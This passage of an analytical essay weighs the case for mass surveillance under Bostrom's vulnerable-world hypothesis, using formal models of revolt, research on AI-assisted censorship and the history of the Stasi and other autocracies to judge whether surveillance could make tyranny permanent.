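Surveillance is central to only one of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, the one in which mass destruction becomes easy enough for the apocalyptic residual to carry out. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage each attack does. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, but civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years if the same five people could make a germ that kills billions.

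Surveillance does much less to prevent harm by states. If a country could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons without suffering retaliation, each side would have a reason to strike first, and watching its own citizens wouldn't change that. Bostrom thinks stronger control at home could make such conflicts worse. Another type of catastrophe resembles a more severe version of global warming, in which billions of people each do a little damage because they benefit from it. Governments can punish polluters afterwards, so they don't have to catch every one in the act. The last type is an accident, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet, so the police would have no plot to uncover.

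Bostrom finds the alternatives to surveillance inadequate if mass destruction becomes easy. Stopping all technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe. Deterrence fails against people who are willing to die. Halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would, he thinks, cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the weapon will be. If one attacker is enough to devastate civilisation, five hundred are almost as dangerous as a thousand.

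That leaves catching people before they act, which he calls preventive policing. It would have to happen everywhere, because a plague released in one unwatched country could spread to all the others. He therefore adds global governance, which would also deal with the conflicts between states that policing can't prevent.

### The freedom tag

To show what intensive preventive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software analyses the recordings in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and any objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring centre reviews the recording and can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed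 for an investigation. Encryption doesn't protect anyone's messages, because the cameras record the screen. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers what else such a system could be used for.

Bostrom calculates that if it cost around $140 to watch one person for a year, watching all eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, less than 1% of world output. That would be affordable, but he doesn't show that the price will fall to $140. The $88,000 in *AGI and Lock-in* is more than 600 times as much because it pays for a watcher of human ability, while the software in the freedom tag only has to detect when to call a human.

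Even that may be hard. If the software raised a false alarm about one wearer in a thousand each day, officers would have to check eight million innocent people. The software would also have to recognise preparations for a kind of attack that nobody has seen before, since that is the danger that motivates the scheme.

Bostrom also expects the system to save money at that price, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. But the hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly condemns. A government that bought the system to stop plagues would have a financial reason to use it for many other purposes.

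### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) to strengthen surveillance and global governance. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against, and he concedes that better social control could help despots survive rebellions. 80,000 Hours rightly considers it a mistake to portray him as an advocate of a global surveillance state. The critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* acknowledges his caveat but still calls the proposal "Bostrom's plan".

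The critics have some reason to be nervous, because the argument, though conditional, could lead governments to build a surveillance system they don't need. Reliable worldwide surveillance would take many years to build, while a blogger might publish instructions for mass destruction a week after a laboratory makes the discovery. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks the added risk might be worth accepting. Governments would have to build the system before they knew whether the world was vulnerable, and if it wasn't, they might never find out.

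Bostrom suggests safeguards that could reduce the danger, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's operation and showing each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could lower the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one begun in a crisis. That could happen, but the careful project would also make it easier for a panicked government to build a worse system later, because part of it would already exist.

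### Fear as a road to tyranny

Caplan worries about people who accept this kind of argument, and on Econlib he quotes his own warning that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government that turns totalitarian. He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that moderation and inaction are underrated, since few problems were as intolerable as they seemed at the time. He gives the example of poverty, where countries that did nothing frequently grew rich, while governments that waged total war on it often starved their people.

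This argument depends heavily on the word "overblown". Poverty usually leaves time to correct a mistake, and an engineered plague might not, so the success of inaction against poverty is weak evidence that it would succeed against a plague. Caplan's warning is more persuasive about global governance than about surveillance, because by his own account the number of independent countries matters far more than telescreens do. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would in theory suffice, and that is very close to the world Caplan fears.

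The system would cause other harms even if honest people ran it well. Bostrom accepts that people who think everything they say is on the record may become guarded and blandly conventional. New ideas often begin as half-formed opinions that people try out on friends, and people wearing microphones would try out fewer of them.

A worldwide system would also create a single point of failure. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that every ambitious group would want to capture it, and that whoever succeeded could oppress or kill billions of people without harming their own narrow interests. The essay also disputes Bostrom's claim that effective global governance would make conflicts between states trivial to solve. Governments can already stop subsidising fossil fuels, but most don't. A world government might likewise choose not to prevent a catastrophe, even if it were able to.

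The essay's alternative is faster technological progress, in the hope that vaccines, protective equipment and other antidotes will arrive in time. If a dangerous invention exposes the world to attack until somebody finds an antidote, finding it sooner reduces the risk. But this assumes that every such invention has an antidote and that civilisation survives long enough to find it. For example, a vaccine that takes a year to develop is little use against a plague that kills most of its victims in a month.

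In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group of people. He suspects that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them, and that expanded surveillance could radicalise more even if its builders mean well. His central example is a fictional scientist in Cixin Liu's *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. The effect seems plausible, but it may not matter much. If halving the residual removes only 5% or 10% of the risk, doubling it should add a similarly modest amount, so surveillance would have to radicalise a great many people before it added more risk than it removed.

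### Comparing the two risks

Surveillance is worth having, on this way of thinking, if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it is expected to cause. Let *p* be the chance of devastation over the next century without surveillance, and *s* the share of that risk which surveillance would remove. Let *t* be the amount by which surveillance raises the chance of lasting totalitarianism. If devastation does harm *D*, lasting totalitarianism does harm *T*, and *C* is the certain cost in money, privacy and free thought, surveillance comes out ahead when

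*p* × *s* × *D* > *t* × *T* + *C*.

The numbers in the table are invented. They leave out *C*, which favours surveillance, and they count one devastation as 100 units of harm.

| Case | Chance of devastation (*p*) | Share prevented (*s*) | Added chance of lasting tyranny (*t*) | Harm of tyranny compared with devastation | Expected harm prevented | Expected harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
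| A | 2% | 50% | 0.5 points | 10 times | 1 | 5 |
| B | 20% | 50% | 0.5 points | 10 times | 10 | 5 |
| C | 2% | 50% | 0.5 points | equal | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 20% | 20% | 0.5 points | 10 times | 4 | 5 |

In case A, surveillance does five times as much harm as good. It does more good than harm if the chance of devastation is raised to 20%, or if permanent tyranny is assumed to be no worse than devastation. Case D is the same as case B except that surveillance is less effective, and the ban is again the better option.

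Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. The half-point increase isn't obviously cautious, since it would more than double the 0.3% that 80,000 Hours guesses for the total risk. If Bostrom is right that a careful system could pre-empt a worse one, *t* might even be negative. The relative harm is partly a moral judgment, but it also depends on how long the harm lasts. Tyranny could be ten times as bad as devastation if people would recover from the devastation but never from the tyranny. The argument for that ratio is much weaker if the tyranny would last only a few decades, or if the weapon would kill everyone.

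The table also compares surveillance with doing nothing, which overstates its benefit. Suppose that closer control of dangerous materials would reduce the 20% risk in case B to 4%. Mass surveillance that prevented half of the remaining risk would then avert 2 units of harm and still add 5. The argument for mass surveillance therefore depends on showing that narrower measures would not remove most of the risk.

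### Watching people and watching things

Nuclear weapons are the best example of a threat that governments can control by means narrower than mass surveillance. Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, an American weapons designer, who said that apart from plutonium and high explosives, a crude bomb would need only a few things from a hardware store. Governments have been able to control plutonium without monitoring everyone who shops at a hardware store, because plutonium is rare, hard to make and useful to almost no one.

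Bostrom suggests that DNA synthesis could similarly be limited to a small number of closely monitored companies, which would make DNA to order so that individuals didn't have their own synthesis machines. The companies could check each order for dangerous sequences and identify the customer. For AI, 80,000 Hours suggests that shared international institutions might monitor where advanced systems are being built and what they could be used for. As long as advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without learning anything about most citizens. Such monitoring could also help against tyranny by revealing that a dictator was building a dangerous system.

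None of this would have worked against the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. Controls on things fail when the ingredients are everywhere, or when knowledge is the only scarce ingredient and it has already spread. They also restrict cooperative actors the most. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that companies such as GE would obey a ban on enriching uranium with lasers, while North Korea might not. Bostrom supports several narrow controls but warns that they cover only some scenarios and may be temporary. For example, if home computers eventually match the computing power of today's data centres, inspectors would have to search homes to find every dangerous AI system.

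Watching things can also amount to watching people, as with licence-plate cameras. A DNA company that checks its customers holds information about individuals, but only those who order DNA. Bostrom would also monitor scientists in some laboratories, even though nobody suspects them. This is still far from mass surveillance, because it covers a small group with unusual access to dangerous materials, and the monitoring can stop when they go home.

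The distinction is hardest to maintain when AI companies scan users' conversations for misuse, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. This fits the definition of mass surveillance, although a company does it rather than a state. The companies scan what millions of people write without suspecting any of them in particular, including what they tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. A company can also describe this as monitoring its product.

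The danger of scanning users' conversations with an AI depends a great deal on what happens after the scan. Software that blocks a dangerous answer and keeps no record gives a government little to use. If the company stores the conversation under the user's name, officials could demand or buy that record, and the same software could search for disloyal opinions if somebody changed its instructions. Counting the chips in the company's data centre wouldn't expose users' opinions, but it also wouldn't identify a user who was asking how to make a plague.

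## Formal models of surveillance and revolt

Surveillance can't make a tyranny permanent unless it stops people from overthrowing the government. Social scientists have built mathematical models of revolt since the 1970s, and some recent ones include a government that watches its opponents. These models are useful for working out exactly what has to be true for surveillance to prevent a revolt, though those conditions may not hold in any real country.

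### How a protest spreads

Many people who hate their government would protest in a crowd but not alone. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) describes this by giving each person a threshold, the share of a group that has to join a riot before he will. Rioting gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any particular rioter. A cautious person therefore has a high threshold, and an instigator, who will riot alone, has a threshold of zero.

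Suppose ten people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, measured in people instead of shares. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, walks into the square, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all ten are protesting. If the police arrest the person with threshold 1 the night before, nobody else is willing to be second, and the instigator protests alone.

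Granovetter's own example has a hundred people, and he changes only one person's threshold, from 1 to 2. He points out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals before the change and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens after it, though the two crowds are almost identical.

The same arrest can also achieve nothing. Suppose the ten thresholds are 0, 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, and the police again remove the person with threshold 1. The two instigators bring out the person with threshold 2, those three bring out the next, and eventually all nine who remain join. This crowd differs from the first only in being slightly angrier, as it might be after a rise in the price of bread, so everyone except the original instigator needs one fewer companion to join.

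Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the general rule in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. A protest reaches everyone in a group of *N* people only if, for every number *L* from zero to *N* − 1, more than *L* people have thresholds of *L* or less. The first crowd meets this condition with nobody to spare, so a single arrest can stop the protest from spreading. The second has a spare person at almost every stage. Police could still prevent the second protest by arresting both instigators, but if they arrested the two most cautious people instead, the other eight would all protest.

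### What the police would have to know

Early detection is about as effective as it can be in the first crowd, where one arrest prevents a protest by ten people. The others may never learn how close they came to protesting. A government that could reliably prevent protests this way would need very little violence.

But it would have to know people's thresholds, which are harder to learn than their opinions. All ten people in the example may want the government gone. The list of disloyal citizens that Amodei imagines would then include all of them, and the police could not use it to choose whom to arrest. They could arrest everyone on a short list, but the list would be very long if most people privately disliked the government.

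Thresholds also change, and the arrest itself may change them. Suppose arresting the person with threshold 1 angers the other nine, so that each of them except the instigator needs one fewer companion to protest. Their thresholds are now 0 through 8, and all nine protest. The arrest fails to prevent the protest even though the police identified the right person.

People who dislike their government have good reason to hide it while the opposition seems weak. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) calls this concealment preference falsification. Because of it, a government can look secure and then lose its support after a small event makes the opposition look slightly bigger. The East European revolutions of 1989 surprised both the participants and the governments that fell. Preference falsification protects a government because each opponent thinks he is nearly alone, but it also keeps the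 government from seeing how many opponents it has.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. Someone may join early on a whim, or lose their nerve and go home. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 people with an average threshold of 25, and chose a spread of thresholds at which small differences between groups matter most. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the protests reached nearly the whole group and the rest failed. When people deviated about 3% of the time, the protests eventually spread to everyone. This happened faster in groups of 1,000, but in groups of ten the outcome remained very unpredictable.

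Arresting known instigators should therefore work better against a small conspiracy than in a large, angry city, where someone else will probably act first eventually. But the simulations gave crowds unlimited time and included no police. If cameras let officers remove each new instigator before anyone follows him, a large crowd loses much of its advantage.

Surveillance may be more effective when it doesn't depend on arresting the right people. If cameras frighten everyone enough that they each need one more companion before joining, neither crowd of ten has an instigator left, and no protest begins. Censorship can have a similar effect. Granovetter recognised that people respond to the participants they can see, so someone who needs four companions will stay at home if censors hide one of the four. Neither method requires the government to know anyone's threshold.

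A regime that relies on fear is less secure than it looks, though. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey because they believe the system sees more than it does. When they see it fail, their fear can turn to anger. In the model, the bluff raises everyone's threshold for revolt, and exposing it lowers many thresholds at once.

### When both sides have better technology

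Phones and social media help people organise, but they also help the police follow them. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, present what they call the first game-theoretic model to include both effects in the contest between a government and opponents it is trying to suppress in advance. This suppression, which they call preventive repression, includes mass surveillance and censorship.

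The model has two players. The government chooses how much effort *r* to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much effort *p* to put into organising. *S*(*r*) is the probability that the government stops the group before it can organise. If that fails, *G*(*p*) is the probability that the group brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability

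[1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*).

Better technology, written *t*, makes an additional unit of effort easier for both sides. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own, although Dragu and Lupu get the same results when the opposition moves second and sees the government's choice imperfectly.

In the model, better technology always leads the government to repress more, both because repression becomes easier and because the government expects its opponents to use the technology too. Better technology also always raises the chance that the government stops the opposition early. The opposition may organise more or less, because organising becomes easier but is also more likely to be futile. If the second effect is larger, people give up trying.

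Dragu and Lupu work through a simple case in which *S*(*r*) = *r* and *G*(*p*) = *p*, and the two sides' efforts cost *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*. The government does best by choosing *r* = *tp*, and the opposition by choosing *p* = *t*(1 − *r*). Both conditions hold when

*r* = *t*² / (1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t* / (1 + *t*²),

so the chance that the government falls is *t* / (1 + *t*²)². The table gives some values.

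| Technology (*t*) | Chance the government stops the opposition early | Opposition's effort (*p*) | Chance the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.1% |

At first, better technology makes the government less secure. The danger to the government peaks when *t* is about 0.58, and further progress makes it safer. Dragu and Lupu describe this turning point as the level beyond which the opposition starts to give up, but in their formula the opposition keeps trying harder until *t* reaches 1. Between 0.58 and 1, the government becomes safer because the improvement in repression outweighs the opposition's additional effort.

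So optimists and pessimists about technology could both be right, at different times. But *t* has no units, and nobody can tell from observing China or Iran whether either country is at 0.5 or 5. The turning point is also specific to this example. The general model doesn't establish that every country has one, or that the chance of the government's fall eventually approaches zero.

The pessimistic case is stronger if rulers can choose which technologies to allow. Dragu and Lupu suggest that facial recognition helps the police while offering little to the opposition. In their model, if a technology makes repression easier without helping the opposition, the government's chance of falling always declines as the technology improves. A ruler who permits facial recognition and blocks messaging apps is therefore better off than one who has to accept both. Even an app that helps only the opposition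 leads to more repression in the model, because the government tries harder to stop a group it expects to be more active.

These results should affect how we read the historical and statistical evidence. If surveillance works by preventing groups from forming, a researcher who studies only organised movements will miss its main effect. A fall in the number of protesters shot by police could also be bad news, because it might mean nobody can organise a protest any more.

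Dragu and Lupu also expect that if legal limits increase the penalties for preventive repression, the government will use less of it and the opposition will organise more. This gives some support for a ban, at least where courts can penalise the government. A ruler who appoints the judges and ignores their decisions faces no such penalty.

### A ruler who doesn't need the public

A mass protest threatens a government partly because the government needs the protesters to grow food, pay taxes and serve in the army. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) considers what happens if AI and robots can do all of this. The essay is about what Carvalho calls a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and its argument about rulers doesn't rest on a formal model of revolt.

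Carvalho argues that owners of capital and workers have depended on each other throughout history. The industrial revolution caused so much upheaval that advanced economies built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution. If production and military power no longer depended on a country's population, the elite would lose its reason to make such concessions. It would have an incentive to undo public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. In his worst case, the elite eventually sees no reason for most people to exist.

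This would change the resistance step of the argument more than better cameras would. In the example of the ten protesters, the police try to stop the crowd from gathering, but in Carvalho's scenario the ruler doesn't have to give the protesters anything even if all ten gather and a hundred thousand more join them.

Dragu and Lupu's simple case can be adapted to show the effect. Suppose automation makes any given amount of protest only a tenth as likely to bring down the government, so that *G*(*p*) = 0.1*p*, and *t* stays at 1. Under the new best choices, the chance that the government falls drops from 25% to about 1%. The government's effort at repression also drops, from 0.5 to about 0.01, because there is so little left to prevent. This fits the conclusion of *AGI and Lock-in* that a ruler with a loyal machine army would have little reason to care about people's opinions.

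A ban on mass surveillance would do very little against a ruler in that position. Carvalho proposes competition policy and changes to political institutions, which are aimed at the concentration of power itself.

### Why fear spoils the data

All these models overstate how easily a government can know what it is doing. In 1998, the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what scholars call the dictator's dilemma. Dragu and Lupu quote him as saying that dictators can't know whether people really worship them or do so "because they command such worship". The more a ruler frightens people, the less he learns from what they tell him. In 1988, after ruling Chile for 15 years, Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum on extending his rule, which he had held because he was confident of winning.

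Technology might reduce this problem. Dragu and Lupu note that listening to everyone's landline calls would have been far too expensive, while software can search and filter messages at much lower cost. They cite research suggesting that the Chinese government lets people complain about some policies, which tells it what they dislike, but removes posts that might help them act together. If that works, the ruler can gather this information without making a revolt more likely.

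In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang doubts that AI can avoid the dilemma, because it has to learn from the same frightened people. When they censor themselves, they leave out the examples of dissent that the software needs. Using an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data, he found that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises.

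*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an earlier version of Yang's work in more detail. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media service, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. Adding more censored posts to the training data barely improved accuracy, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write freely, improved it significantly.

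That last result makes the finding less reassuring. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and if that text includes plenty of uncensored writing in the relevant language, the developers have already supplied much of the remedy Yang identified. His experiment also concerned the censorship of posts. A government that records private conversations and movements has other evidence, although people who know about the recordings will become careful in private too.

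Recognising a dissident's vocabulary is also much easier than predicting who will join a protest. A model trained on Twitter might learn every coded insult for the president, but it still couldn't easily tell the person with threshold 1 from the person with threshold 9 if neither posts anything political.

Caplan considered free countries a danger to totalitarian ones, but on Yang's account they also help totalitarian governments by producing honest data. This matters for the global version of the lock-in claim. A totalitarian world government would have no free neighbours to threaten it, but it would also have no new uncensored text from which to learn how people talk when they are angry.

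Like ordinary citizens, officials distort the data. Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that officials in authoritarian systems manipulate the statistics their careers depend on, and that machine learning won't fix this political problem. It may make things worse, because if biased software sends police to one district, they find more offences there, and the new records appear to confirm the bias. Democracies have this problem too, but their journalists and opposition parties can complain about it. Farrell describes the essay's claims as plausible rather than proven, which seems right.

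*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* applies the problem of false alarms, which would also affect the freedom tag, to the search for dissidents. If software that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If the police set it to flag fewer people, they will miss more real threats. The article argues that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic.

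That is too strong, because the police don't have to arrest everyone the software flags. A second check that is also 99% accurate, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would leave about 100 innocent people alongside nearly all of the ten threats. A competent secret police force could investigate 110 people by hand. The better reason for doubt is that the two checks would probably make related mistakes, since an organiser who has learned to look harmless to one system may also look harmless to the next.

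A government can also misjudge its people for decades and stay in power, as long as the soldiers obey when it turns out to be wrong. A commenter on Farrell's post pointed out that the Chinese regime has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on what its people think, and suggested that a loyal elite and the party's close ties to the army explain more of its survival.

### The loyalty of the people who do the watching

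Dragu and Lupu treat the government as a single player. They recognise that leaders rely on agents to carry out repression, but their model includes these agents only as part of the cost of repression, which covers the agents' pay and the government's losses when they don't do what it wants. The model therefore excludes the possibility that a general or intelligence chief seizes power.

This matters little for whether a protest will succeed next year, but a great deal for whether the regime will be permanent. Suppose Dragu and Lupu's contest is repeated every year with *t* at 10, which goes well beyond anything they claim. The chance of a successful revolt is then about 0.1% a year, and the government has a 91% chance of surviving a century. If insiders also have a 2% chance of removing it each year, an invented number, its chance of surviving the century falls to 12%. Even perfect surveillance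 of the public would raise that only to 13%.

Protests and coups are linked, since generals may dare to act only during mass protests. Preventing protests would then make coups less likely too. Granovetter's model also applies to officials, who may be willing to disobey an order once enough of their colleagues have. A ruler would want to know their thresholds even more than the public's. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, notes that managing threats from the elite requires credible information about what its members intend, and they have at least as much reason as anyone to hide it.

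Steven Feldstein argues that one advantage of AI for autocrats is that it helps with the loyalty of subordinates. His reason is much the same as Barak's for worrying about surveillance that needs few human staff. But a smaller staff may also find it easier to conspire, because two people who control the system can agree in a single conversation.

The ruler would also depend more heavily on whoever builds and runs the software. Carvalho expects that leading AI companies could become able to launch "the equivalent of national strikes" by denying countries access to their systems. This would expose a dictator to pressure from his supplier even if he no longer feared strikes by workers. He could nationalise the company, but he would still need engineers he could trust, or AI systems that stayed loyal without them, and none of these models covers how he would get either.

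## How past regimes with mass surveillance ended

East Germany had one of the densest surveillance networks in history, but that was not enough to prevent a revolution. Its government fell within months in the autumn of 1989, while the network was still intact. However, the state had lasted forty years, most of them with little open resistance, so the case also provides some evidence that surveillance helps regimes stay in power.

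### What the Stasi had on file

By 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of 16.4 million people. That was one for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595, according to *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012), an article on the Stasi's archive. The Stasi also had 189,000 unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. Employees and informers together made up about one in 59 East Germans. *Citizen Spies* (2008), by the German broadcaster DW, gives an earlier figure of 174,000 informers, and some economists use 142,000 for the 1980s, but all three figures are roughly one percent of the population.

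The Stasi's central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans. Some personal files contain only a few pages from a routine security check, while others fill more than a hundred volumes and document much of a person's life. Officers opened mail, listened to telephone calls and secretly broke into flats, according to BStU, the agency that took over the files.

The files also record what the Stasi did with its information. It had people removed from their jobs and used secret measures, which it called *Zersetzung*, to demoralise opponents until they gave up. Officers often spread distorted stories about a person that contained enough truth to make his friends suspicious. Students who seemed disloyal could lose the chance to go to university, and the families of dissidents regularly got into trouble too. Most people knew informers were everywhere, but not who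 they were. Jedlitschka thinks the myth of an all-seeing Stasi was crucial to the regime's power.

### Why knowledge did not save the regime

East Germans had already tried to bring down the government once, in June 1953, when strikes and demonstrations spread across the country. The Stasi, then three years old, had not anticipated them. Soviet troops put down the uprising, and the Stasi expanded greatly afterwards.

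*A Glimpse of Freedom* (2021) compares municipalities on either side of the line where the Western and Soviet armies met at the end of the war. Those that Western forces had occupied first were about 15 percentage points more likely to protest eight years later, in 1953, an effect equal to 68% of the average rate. This fits Caplan's view that contact with freer societies weakens totalitarian rule, though here the contact seems to have affected ordinary people rather than party officials.

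The speed of the East German government's collapse in 1989 stunned Stasi employees as much as everyone else, Jedlitschka writes, even though the Stasi was by then much harder to surprise than it had once been. Dissident activity had been growing for a decade, the informers were still in place, and the state knew how many people in each district had applied to leave the country. By the autumn, hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating, which made the government's unpopularity obvious without informers. The Stasi employees' surprise fits Kuran's account of why the revolutions of 1989 surprised the governments that fell.

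Better information might not have helped the Stasi much. Its methods worked on individuals and small groups. An officer could ruin an organiser's career or turn the members of a discussion circle against each other, but he couldn't do this to several hundred thousand demonstrators in a month. A government facing a crowd of that size has to use force or give way. The Soviet army suppressed the protests in 1953 but did not intervene in 1989.

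Erich Mielke, who had run the Stasi since 1957, left his post on 7 November 1989, two days before the Berlin Wall opened. Stasi officers shredded and burned files, and the smoke revealed what they were doing. Protesters occupied the Stasi's office in Erfurt on 4 December and stormed its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. The government dissolved the Stasi that month.

The regime had survived an uprising it hadn't foreseen, yet decades of preparation didn't save it from a later one. This suggests that force mattered more than information, although the two events were 36 years apart and differed in many other ways.

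The Stasi may well have broken up many opposition groups that would otherwise have grown, and there was no second nationwide uprising until 1989. But other things also kept people quiet. Around 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961. After the government built the Berlin Wall, only about 0.1% of the population managed to emigrate each year, and many of those who stayed decided to make the best of it. Soviet troops were also in the country throughout. Because the Wall, the troops and the Stasi's informers were all in place at once, nobody can say how much of the calm was due to the informers.

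### The lasting costs of Stasi spying

Surveillance can also weaken resistance by making people afraid to trust each other, even if it catches nobody. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) tested whether Stasi spying had this effect.

Lichter and colleagues studied the effects of Stasi surveillance by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. These counties resembled each other in most respects and lived under the same laws, because East Germany's government was extremely centralised. But the Stasi's district offices decided for themselves how to secure their territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could have been misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already distrustful or rebellious. To exclude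 such local reasons, the researchers predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district, and used only the part of the difference between neighbours that this average explained.

The share of active informers in the population averaged 0.38% in the 1980s and ranged from 0.12% to 1.03% across East German counties. Lichter and colleagues took their outcomes from a survey that has followed East Germans since June 1990, and classified people by where they lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

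The study's estimated effects are for an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which is 0.14 percentage points, or more than a third of the average. With that increase, trust in strangers, which the survey measured in 2003 and 2008, was lower by about 0.1 of a standard deviation. Political interest was lower by 0.26 of a standard deviation, and the share of people intending to vote was 4.5 percentage points lower. People earned about €84 a month less, roughly the expected loss from 0.6 fewer years of schooling. They also spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed and were 1.6 points less likely to become self-employed.

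These differences don't seem to be older than the Stasi. Within the pairs of counties, the density of informers was unrelated to unemployment, turnout or support for extremist parties in 1933. But the density of informers didn't change much across district borders, which weakens the design. Neighbouring counties differed by 0.149 percentage points on average if a district border ran between them, and by 0.121 points if they were in the same district. The study also can't show how much the Stasi harmed East Germany as a whole, because it watched every county.

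People who distrust strangers and ignore politics are hard to organise, so the results support one part of the resistance step. But Lichter and colleagues did not test whether heavily watched counties protested less in 1989, and the regime fell despite whatever damage the Stasi had done to trust.

The harm also outlasted the agency by almost two decades, which is a reason to object to mass surveillance even if no regime will be permanent. But lasting harm is different from lock-in. By the time of the survey, the people who still distrusted strangers could vote in free elections and read their own Stasi files.

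### Endings that surveillance could and could not prevent

Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and ended because it lost a war. Closer surveillance of Germans would not have stopped the Allied armies.

The Soviet Union's collapse began with reforms chosen by its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. More surveillance of the public would not have kept him from becoming leader. It might have helped the government keep control later, when his reforms had given people room to organise, but only if the government had been willing to suppress those who did.

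East Germany had more than three times as many secret police per head as the Soviet Union, but its regime did not last nearly as long. This comparison is weak evidence about whether surveillance prolongs a regime, because East Germany depended on Soviet protection and the two regimes ended within about two years of each other. East Germany's collapse does show that domestic surveillance can't protect a government whose ally withdraws its support.

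North Korea is the best historical support for the permanence claim. 80,000 Hours counts 76 years of rule by the Kim family, which is still in power. Surveillance has probably helped, but North Korea also has closed borders, nuclear weapons and a powerful neighbour that doesn't want it to collapse, and it has twice passed power from father to son. Any of these could explain much of the regime's survival.

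Of the 16 communist states that existed in 1988, five ceased to exist within a few years, one descended into warlordism, five became democracies, and five kept their communist governments (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014, *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*). Secret police were a normal part of communist rule, so having them can't explain which governments survived. East Germany, which had an unusually large force, was one of the countries that ceased to exist.

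### How long autocracies usually last

Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules that determine who can lead and whose interests count. Egypt's regime continued when Mubarak succeeded Sadat, but when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979, one autocratic regime ended and another began.

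The median regime lasted 14 years, but the median was only eight for military regimes and for personalist ones, in which a single ruler controls policy and appointments. Military regimes had the highest risk of collapse, about 13% a year, compared with about 2% for monarchies. This gives Caplan's theory some support, because monarchies are the obvious case of autocracies with a settled rule of succession, but there were few of them and they differ from military regimes in other ways. The way autocrats share and pass on power is associated with a more than sixfold difference in the yearly risk of collapse, in data that mostly predate AI surveillance.

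Autocracy often continues after a regime ends. More than half of the breakdowns led to another autocratic regime, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. The median unbroken period of autocracy in a country was 23 or 28 years, depending on which of two other datasets one uses to define democracy. Someone living in such a country may not care much whether one dictatorship has lasted fifty years or five have lasted ten years each. A new dictator can also inherit his predecessor's surveillance system, so surveillance could conceivably prolong autocracy even if it did little to keep any particular autocrat in power.

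Most of these regimes were not totalitarian, and the data can't be used to reliably estimate the lifespan of the few that were. The data are still useful for judging how unusual a regime would have to be to last for centuries.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose a regime has the same risk of collapse, *h*, every year. Its chance of surviving for *t* years is then

exp(−*ht*),

and its mean life is 1/*h*. A mean life of 30 years, for example, implies a yearly risk of about 3.3%. That is already generous to autocrats, because with a constant risk, the median of 14 years that Geddes and colleagues found would imply a mean of only about 20.

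| Yearly risk of collapse (*h*) | Mean life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 30 years | 3.6% | 1 in 300 trillion |
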